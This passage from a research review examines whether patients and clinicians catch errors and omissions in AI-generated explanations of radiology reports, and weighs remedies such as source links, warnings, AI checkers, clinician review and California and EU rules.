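The paper is also inconsistent about when the AI's reasons helped. According to the abstract, they helped more when the AI was highly confident, but in the detailed results they had a clear effect only when its confidence was low. The detailed results make more sense, since a reason is most useful when the suggestion is doubtful, but the experiment can't support a firm conclusion either way.

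### What readers judge by

Readers who can't check the facts have to judge an answer by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' token probabilities. The 301 participants, all in the US, each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions covered general knowledge and academic subjects, and the researchers chose them so that the models would get 50% to 63% right.

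| Model | AUROC of the model's token probability | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the academic questions, they also overestimated how often the answers were right. The model's internal numbers were a useful sign that an answer might be wrong, but its ordinary prose did not include this information.

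A second experiment varied the length of the answers and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them pick out the right answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

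Readers were much more confident in an answer that began with "I am sure" than in one that began with "I am not sure", even though Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases regardless of how likely the answer was to be right. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's token probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People evidently respond to expressions of doubt, so a model that sounds sure of a wrong answer is likely to mislead them.

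Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had almost no effect. Participants rated how confident the advice sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Right advice averaged about 5.4 when worded firmly and 5.3 when worded tentatively, while wrong advice averaged 4.0 and 4.1. This result probably differs from Steyvers's because the tentative answers used mild words such as "probably", which are easier to overlook than "I am not sure". Advice also seems to have sounded less confident to participants when they disagreed with it.

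Radiology reports express doubt mostly in mild phrases, so an explanation that keeps the radiologist's "probably" may still not make the reader more cautious.

People also can't always correct an answer they doubt. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. A patient who distrusts an explanation may similarly replace it with a worse guess unless they can ask someone.

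People can also be overconfident in their own judgement. In another of Shekar's experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at around 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Recognising an error is a different task from recognising an AI's writing, but this result gives little reason to expect that people's confidence would match their accuracy any better when they look for errors.

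### Evidence from people using chatbots

If users noticed errors, the more accurate medical chatbots might attract better reviews. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found that among the 1,000 most used custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03) or with reviews (between −0.04 and 0.07). The paper concludes that user feedback reflects activity rather than accuracy.

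However, they measured each chatbot's accuracy with a single exam scenario, asked five times. One scenario is a poor measure of a chatbot's general accuracy, so the correlation could be close to zero even if users noticed every error. People also choose chatbots for reasons other than accuracy, such as a familiar name.

People can also reach wrong conclusions when using a model that performs well on its own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical problems and had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison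 group.

The trial covered symptoms, not reports, and didn't measure whether people could spot a wrong answer. The paper attributes the poor results to the interaction between users and models. Someone who pastes in a whole radiology report avoids part of this problem, because the model has all the findings. The problem may return with a follow-up question, such as whether the nodule explains the cough, because the answer depends on details the patient may not think to mention.

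## How does it differ when the reader is a clinician?

Clinicians have far more to check an AI answer against than patients do. In what seems to be the only large experiment on both groups, wrong AI answers made laypeople less accurate but barely changed physicians' accuracy. This result probably overstates how well physicians resist bad advice, because their task was so hard that their accuracy was low even without it. In a smaller test, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients missed about two thirds of the planted errors.

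### What each reader can check

Clinicians rarely need a plain-language explanation of a report. They mostly see AI text as a draft to send to a patient, a summary for the record or a suggested diagnosis, so the research on clinicians covers those tasks. It can therefore only be compared indirectly with research on patients.

| | Patient | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| The scan | Usually can't interpret it | Can look at it, or ask the radiologist |
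| The original report | Often has it, but struggles with the wording | Can read it directly |
| Earlier results and notes | Memory, and whatever the portal shows | The hospital's record |
| Medical knowledge | Usually little | Training and similar past cases |
| Symptoms and personal history | Knows them first-hand | Knows what the patient or the record reports |
| Use of the answer | Deciding whether to worry, call or have the next scan | Writing to the patient, or choosing tests and treatment |
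| Who else may catch an error | A clinician, if the patient consults one | Colleagues, the radiologist and the patient |

Medical knowledge can help a reader notice what an explanation has left out. The plain version of the invented CT report describes the lung nodule as "probably a scar" and then recommends another scan in six months. A clinician may wonder why a scar needs another scan, open the original report and find "cannot exclude early malignancy" within seconds. A patient reading the same explanation has no reason to see a conflict between the scar and the follow-up scan.

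Patients are better able than clinicians to spot errors about their own history, as in the case of the pianist whose notes wrongly recorded no hand pain. But fewer people are in a position to catch the errors a patient misses, and many of those in the KFF poll did not follow up with a provider after asking an AI about their health.

### Laypeople judging moles

*Nature Medicine* published the direct comparison on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments with 776 participants in total.

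In spring 2024, 623 adults without medical training took a short tutorial on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each then judged whether 12 photographs showed melanomas or ordinary moles. An image classifier gave its own diagnosis for each photograph and was right about exactly 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats:

- the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score
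- a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images

GPT-4V didn't make the diagnosis. It received the classifier's answer and wrote reasons for it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each format. The last column is calculated from the other figures, as explained below.

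| Format | AI right | AI wrong | Overall | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The AI was right in 83.3% of cases, and weighting the two changes for written explanations by how often each occurred reproduces the overall gain:

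$$0.833 \times 13.4 - 0.167 \times 21.1 \approx 7.7$$

If the AI is right with probability $a$, laypeople gain on average when

$$13.4\,a > 21.1\,(1-a)$$

which means $a$ must be above about 61%. This assumes that people would react in the same way to a less accurate AI, although they might well start to distrust it.

The AI needs nearly the same accuracy to break even in all four formats. Compared with the bare diagnosis, written explanations increased both the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, but together they widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong answers by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Most of the harm occurred even without an explanation, since laypeople lost 14.6 points when they saw only a wrong diagnosis and its score.

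Accuracy fell by 21 points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13 when it was right, but the larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that people believed the AI more readily when it was wrong. Someone who starts at about 70% accuracy can lose up to 70 points but gain at most 30. If participants started at the same accuracy on both kinds of photograph, right answers with written explanations produced 44% of the possible gain, and wrong ones produced 30% of the possible loss. People were somewhat selective, but not nearly enough to avoid the AI's errors.

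One of those errors was an unusual but benign mole that the classifier labelled a melanoma. GPT-4V supported the label by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a real warning sign of melanoma that participants had just learned in the tutorial. Written explanations could also persuade participants even when dermatologists had rated them poor. When the AI was right, these poor explanations raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points more than equally poor heat maps did.

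Nearly all of the overall improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The AI mostly reduced false alarms and did little to help people recognise cancer.

### Physicians and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. In summer 2024, each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, including Lyme disease, eczema and a skin lymphoma, and entered up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

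Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. With it, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest when the AI gave only a diagnosis and score (25.8 points) and smallest when it gave a written explanation (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed in any format.

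Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall". Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes lead author Orson Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so theirs couldn't have fallen by 21 points. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician follows bad advice by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer would be a much better test.

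Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments aren't directly comparable. To compare levels of training on one task, they gave the physicians' photographs to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

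The difference is small, and the measure is flawed because someone who ignored the AI but didn't recognise the diseases would also count as deferential. At 11.5% accuracy, such a person would get two photographs in a row wrong 78% of the time. The students may therefore have deferred more, or they may have known less dermatology.

Columbia DBMI also reports that resistance to wrong advice "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the detailed results don't show a steady increase. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, deference was 16 points less common among those with 10 to 20 years, but only 3 points less common among those with more than 20 years, and the 3-point difference could be chance. At least one of the physicians gave an age under 18, so the online recruitment may have let in some careless respondents or people who weren't physicians.

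### Why photographs are an imperfect stand-in for reports

People judging a mole can see it and form their own opinion. Patients with a CT report usually have no opinion of the scan to compare with the AI's, so they might defer to the AI more than the participants did. But they can check the AI's explanation against the radiologist's written conclusion, and the participants had no such text.

The classifier's mistakes were wrong labels, which a reader could see and dispute, while explanations of reports often go wrong by leaving something out. The explanations are also right much more often than the classifier, which was wrong on one photograph in six. At an error rate of 7%, the average reader would be well above the break-even point, though this wouldn't help someone whose explanation was wrong.

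In a randomised study in *JAMA Dermatology*, reported by Lutton (2026), an AI tool helped laypeople name skin conditions correctly (22.8%, compared with 7.9% without it) but didn't improve their understanding of the next steps. For the patient with the lung nodule, the next step matters most.

### When physicians see the AI's answer first

The physicians whose accuracy held steady had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Other participants saw the AI's answer together with the photograph. When the AI explained its answer in writing, the share of physicians who deferred to it was 19 percentage points higher in this second group, the largest increase for any format.

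Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the firewall. Xu and colleagues assigned the order at random, so the flaw in their measure of deference matters less here. But the groups averaged only 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points is about four people. After adjustment for differences between participants, the increase was 12 points, with a confidence interval from a 4-point decrease to a 29-point increase, so it could be chance. Laypeople also deferred more when the AI went first, by about 8 points on average, but that could be chance too. The order did not affect the overall accuracy of the final answers in either experiment.

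This possibility still deserves attention because many clinicians read the AI's draft before composing a reply, and may never form an independent view of what the reply should contain.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

Clinicians seem to follow wrong advice on a task where they have more to lose. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI's help. All had training in chest X-rays, but the study did not aim to recruit specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 images, 20 in each of four formats: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

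Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance, even though they contained the expressions of certainty and doubt usual in radiology reports. The AI that wrote them was a specialised model that had learned from real reports. Adding a heat map reduced the overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format.

Three radiologists also rated the factual accuracy of each explanation, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and gave a poor explanation, which helped participants catch the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI.

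A clinician who checks an explanation sentence by sentence could therefore find nothing false and still accept a wrong conclusion. The plain version of the lung report has this problem, since every sentence in it matches the original.

### Errors in messages to patients

Drafting replies to patients is closer to explaining a report, and a clinician often reviews the draft before the patient sees it. Biro and colleagues tested how well this review works, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or an omission that could harm the patient. The physicians came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

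For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to correct it adequately. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts with no edits, so in about three cases out of ten they edited the draft without adequately correcting the error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

With only 20 physicians, each miss rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The published summaries also don't report false alarms, where physicians changed drafts that were already correct. The physicians corrected 25% to 35% of the errors, while lay readers in the experiments on health questions doubted 13% to 59% of the wrong or questionable answers. These figures don't show that physicians are no better than laypeople at finding errors, because the physicians had to repair the text as well as doubt it, and the errors were different. But their training clearly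 didn't make them reliable at catching errors.

Clinicians do better when finding errors is their main task. The radiologists in the Munich trial caught errors and omissions in the simplified CT reports before release, though no one knows how many they missed. Even specialists grading answers can be too lenient. In the study by Shin and colleagues, the two radiologists at first accepted the answer that played down four broken ribs.

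Clinicians accept AI-drafted replies less readily in everyday use than the experiment by Biro and colleagues might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. This is only partly reassuring, because clinicians can edit a draft without checking its facts. Some edits just shorten the text, since the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

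Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 real conversations to compare drafts from six commercial AI models with what physicians wrote, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. The drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) emphasises the extra editing this causes. The study doesn't show how many of these problems physicians would catch.

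A second clinician can catch what the first one misses. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, tried AI summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions, according to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of physicians' text. The senior doctors who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts, so they caught some AI errors that the residents had missed. Often no second clinician reviews a message to a patient, so the patient is the next person who could notice an error.

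### What a confidence score is worth to each reader

Laypeople in the mole experiment who saw the AI's bare diagnosis also saw its confidence score, but wrong diagnoses still lowered their performance by 14.6 points. The main results don't show whether this score was lower when the AI was wrong, so the participants may have ignored a useful warning or may never have received one.

Written explanations seem to have had opposite effects on how well laypeople's and physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other formats. Among physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations. This is encouraging, but the reported significance of the 0.49 correlation suggests that it came from only about 26 physicians.

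Even a perfectly calibrated score helps only a reader who can do something about a low one. Suppose an explanation has a confidence of $c$, a check finds an existing error with probability $d$, the check costs $k$, and catching an error is worth $B$. The check is worthwhile when

$$(1-c)\,d\,B > k \quad\text{or}\quad c < 1 - \frac{k}{d\,B}$$

The following figures are invented and assume that catching an error is worth 200 minutes of anyone's time.

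| Check | Time | Chance of finding an error | Worthwhile if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician compares the explanation with the report | 2 minutes | 80% | 99% |
| Patient compares the two texts with a dictionary | 20 minutes | 10% | Never |
| Patient asks the clinic | 20 minutes | 80% | 87.5% |

A clinician has reason to check the report when the score is 95% but can move on when it is 99.5%. For a patient working alone, checking isn't worth the effort at any score, because it is slow and rarely finds anything. If someone at the clinic will answer, the patient can use the score to decide whether to call, though the call also takes up the clinic's time.

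The score would also have to fall below 87.5% often enough to be useful, and mainly when the explanation was wrong. The models that Shin and colleagues tested rarely gave low scores, even to inadequate answers. A clinician with several explanations could still use small differences between high scores to decide which to check first, but a patient with only one explanation couldn't make that comparison.

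## What helps a patient avoid being misled by a confident error?

The most promising remedy is to have someone compare the explanation with the original report and look for what is missing. A clinician can do this, and a second AI probably can too if it has both texts and clear instructions. Links from the explanation to the report help a little, but most people don't open them. General warnings reduced errors in some experiments but barely changed them in another. Wording that reflects the model's confidence can't reveal an omission. The disclosure rules mostly require a label. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on other tasks, so their value to patients reading about their own scans is partly guesswork.

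### Links to the original report

A hospital or chatbot can show the report beside the explanation and link each sentence of the explanation to the passage it came from. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how links affect whether people accept an AI's answer. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation from GPT-4o, some with three web links, some with both and some with neither.

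| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was so high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong, while links alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The second and fourth rows are closest to a patient's situation, because a simplified report is all explanation. In that comparison, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six percentage points.

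One reason for the small effect is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may already have been more careful. Links can also reassure people who don't read them. When the AI gave no explanation, adding links to its wrong answer raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

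Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two thirds of the continent's population, but the figures given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for the reader. This wouldn't help with the invented lung report, because its plain version is consistent.

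Links from an AI explanation to the report might help a patient notice an omission, depending on how much text they highlight. For example, the explanation's sentence "It is probably a scar left by an old infection" is based on a sentence in the report's impression that says "probably a granuloma", followed immediately by "cannot exclude early malignancy". A link that highlights the whole sentence will show the patient the omitted clause, but one that highlights only the matching words will leave that clause unmarked.

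A better design might also mark every part of the report that the explanation doesn't cover. This would highlight the clause about malignancy, but also harmless omissions such as "CT of the chest without contrast". On a full-page report, the patient could have to find one important gap among a dozen harmless ones, all in medical language. The links would cost the hospital little, but they would leave most of the checking to the patient. Participants in the experiment spent about 1.4 minutes on a wrong answer with an explanation and links, compared with just over a minute without links.

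### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is the easiest remedy to provide, and many chatbots already carry one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI offered a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten of them, always those with the same ratio of dark to light cells.

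In the first experiment, some students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misjudged the ten pictures on which the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Warning | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
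| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 1 (175 students) | "80% correct" | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General | 17% | 30% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General | 32% | 35% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but did almost nothing in the third, which used the same warning and task. Across the two experiments, people made errors on about 24% of these pictures with the warning and 32% without it. A third group in the last experiment worked without the AI and made errors on 4%, so even the people who received a warning would have done much better without the AI.

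The third experiment then had everyone judge more pictures without the AI. On the kind of picture the AI had got wrong, the error rate was 15% among people who had been warned, 24% among those who had used the AI without a warning, and 6% among those who had never used it. The paper interprets this as evidence that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did clearly worse than the people who had worked alone. But this evidence is weak, because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

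People also can't tell from a general warning which answer to doubt. In the first experiment, students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed many of its wrong answers even though they knew it made mistakes. They later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the actual 17%.

When the warnings worked, they didn't make people noticeably worse at judging the other pictures, probably because a cautious participant could look at the cells on the screen. A patient who reads only the plain version of the lung report has no similar evidence to check. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to the statements about the nodule's size, the lymph nodes and the scar, which are all correct.

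A more specific warning might work better, such as "This summary may leave out the radiologist's doubts. Look in your report for 'cannot exclude' or 'suspicious for'." It would at least direct the patient to the right clause. None of the three experiments included such a warning, and people may stop noticing any message shown above every explanation. Warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

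### Wording that follows the model's confidence

Readers respond to phrases such as "I am not sure", so a chatbot could use them when its confidence is low. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier studies, some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people and others did not. Success also depends on whether the model's confidence is informative.

In the experiment by Shin and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own answers out of 10. If it had used tentative wording only for answers it scored below 8, more than nine in ten of the answers the AI judge graded inadequate would still have sounded confident. If learning to trust the confident wording made readers less likely to check, they would have been slightly worse off than readers who ignored it.

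A company could base the wording on token probability or on how well repeated answers agree. These measures often separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. But neither solves the problem of omissions, because the plain version of the lung report has no sentence about malignancy for the model to mark as uncertain.

This kind of wording could even make the explanation harder to interpret. If the chatbot writes "I think it is probably a scar", the patient can't tell whether the doubt comes from the radiologist or the chatbot. An explanation that included both kinds of doubt would have to attribute each one, for example with "the radiologist thinks this is probably a scar but could not rule out early cancer".

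### A second AI as a checker

A second model could check every explanation before the patient reads it. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted errors in radiology reports, not in explanations of them, and the results appear to conflict. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues state in their title that GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B "fail to detect clinically relevant errors". In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o caught 88% of the errors.

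Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues made four altered copies of each of 256 reports, with one error in each copy. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) detected an error in 66.5% of the copies and Llama 3.3 in 54.0%. The paper states that the models missed most of the consequential errors, but its figures support this for only some types of error. The table combines the paper's results for CT, MRI and X-ray.

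| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion moved from the right frontal lobe to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Physically impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | "Progressive" cancer in place of "stable" | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent scan after a normal result | 78% | 66% |

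Salam and colleagues planted 397 errors in 100 reports, including typing errors, wrong numbers, and missing or added words. GPT-4o (June 2024 version) found 95% of the wrong numbers and 93% of the missing or added words, but only 76% of the mismatches between the findings and the impression. GPT-4.1 did about as well on contradictory diagnoses, a similar kind of error, finding 79%, so much of the gap between the two overall results probably comes from the mix of errors. A wrong unit of measurement is visible in the text, but noticing that calcifications can't be metal takes some knowledge of the body.

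The two studies also used different prompts. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues deliberately used a basic one, asking whether the report contained an error and, if so, which of four types it was. Salam and colleagues tried several prompts on other reports and kept the one that seemed to work best. In that prompt, they told the model to act as a radiology specialist and described the five kinds of error they had planted. This presumably helped, but neither team compared prompts on the same reports, so the size of the effect is unknown.

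More detail in the prompt doesn't always help. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B extra training on chest X-ray reports with planted errors. This improved its detection of every kind of error they tested, but then adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered its scores for every kind.

A useful checker must also avoid flagging correct text. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues scored only reports that contained an error, so a model that flagged every report would have detected 100% of them. Salam and colleagues included 20 clean reports, and their four models raised one false alarm in 80 checks. That is encouraging, but with only 20 clean reports per model, the study could easily have missed a false alarm rate of 10%.

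Sun and colleagues then ran their trained model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports, where errors are much rarer, and kept the 606 in which both models flagged the same type of error. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. So about a fifth of the flags were false if one radiologist's confirmation is enough, and about half if both must confirm, even though the two models had agreed on every flag. Nobody checked the unflagged reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

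Checking an explanation should be easier in one respect, because a checker that has both texts can compare the explanation with the report. Even then, a model that checks only for false statements could approve the plain version of the lung report, which contains none.

The instructions should therefore have the checker list every finding, recommendation and expression of doubt in the report, then mark whether the explanation includes each one. For the lung report, the list would include "cannot exclude early malignancy", and the checker would have to find a matching phrase in the explanation or mark it as missing. GPT-4o's 93% detection rate for missing or added words suggests that a good model would usually succeed. But if the checker resembles the model that wrote the explanation, both may treat the same phrase as unimportant.

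This remedy is fast, since the models in the study by Salam and colleagues took about ten seconds per report. It is also the only kind of check that a patient can do at home without medical knowledge. They can paste in the report again, preferably in a new chat, and ask which of the radiologist's doubts and recommendations the explanation left out, instead of asking "are you sure?" The reply may also contain errors, but it would give the patient a specific question to ask at the clinic.

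### Review by a clinician before release

A clinician can compare the explanation with the original report and correct it before the patient sees it, as the radiologist did in the Munich trial. For the lung report, this would very probably restore the missing clause, provided the clinician opened the original. But in the test by Biro and colleagues, physicians who reviewed AI drafts left about two thirds of the planted errors uncorrected, so the benefit of requiring review depends on how carefully clinicians read.

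If comparing the texts takes two minutes, a hospital that sends out 100,000 explanations a year would need about 3,300 hours of review, or roughly two full-time clinicians. If clinicians reviewed only the explanations flagged by an AI checker, and it flagged a tenth of them, as Shin's AI judge did, the review would take about 330 hours. But that judge missed about a third of the inadequate answers, and similar misses at the hospital would reach patients without review.

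Delay may be a bigger obstacle in the United States, where hospitals generally can't hold back the report until the explanation is approved. At the Mayo Clinic, outpatients who opened their report within a day typically did so about an hour after its release. If the reviewed explanation arrives the next morning, many patients will already have read the original, and some will have pasted it into a chatbot. English hospitals that wait several weeks before releasing results have plenty of time to review explanations, but their patients also wait that long for the report itself.

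One way to avoid the delay is to generate the explanation while the radiologist is finishing the report, so the same person approves both. The radiologist would still remember the case and know how seriously to take "cannot exclude". But they would have to read an explanation for every scan, including those whose patients never open the portal.

### What the rules require

California has the most specific rule. Since 1 January 2025, AB 3030 has required health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information. The message must also explain how to contact a human, according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), which reproduces a newer state law. The requirement seems to cover an AI explanation of a CT report sent by a hospital.

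The law exempts any message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, as *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) notes in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*. This gives hospitals a reason to review explanations, but patients may not learn that an AI wrote them. The exemption depends on whether a clinician reviewed the message, not on how well. A physician who read a faulty draft and sent it unchanged, as many did in the test by Biro and colleagues, would presumably qualify.

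California's governor signed the newer law, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026. It prohibits health facilities and medical offices from using AI to perform on its own any clinical function that legally requires a licence. It also requires them to take reasonable steps to let clinicians use their own judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. It is unclear how much of this applies to explanations of reports. The law exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as "assisting patients to find information at their request", and its definition of clinical decision support excludes patient education. A company could argue that a plain-language report is patient education, although deciding whether a patient needs to know about a possible cancer surely takes some judgement.

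Consumer chatbots mostly fall outside these rules. AB 3030 covers health care organisations, so it doesn't apply when a patient pastes a report into ChatGPT at home. AB 1979 covers companies that market a chatbot as supporting health services, but it only requires them to follow the state's medical privacy law. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), written before the bill passed, notes that such a company does not become a health care provider under any other law. Another California law, AB 489, has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed professionals since January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. None of the three laws would require a chatbot used this way to include the radiologist's doubt in its explanation.

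In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a human can oversee them effectively. Vicente and Matute explain that the person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but they add that current legislation doesn't define adequate oversight. These duties don't apply yet, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives their start dates as December 2027 and August 2028. They also concern the people who supervise a system, so they would offer little to a patient using a chatbot alone.

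In the US, the EU and the UK, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Software for diagnosing disease or guiding treatment can count, and its maker must then generally show that it is safe and works. A general chatbot usually doesn't count, and companies often state, as OpenAI does, that their health features are not for diagnosis or treatment. A tool that only rewords a report is harder to classify, because its maker can call it a translation aid even though a patient may well decide whether to have the next scan based on what it leaves in.

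Under California's disclosure rule, the patient with the lung nodule would learn that an AI wrote the explanation and how to reach someone at the clinic. The disclosure would not identify the missing clause, but the contact details could be useful if the patient thought to ask why a scar needs another scan.
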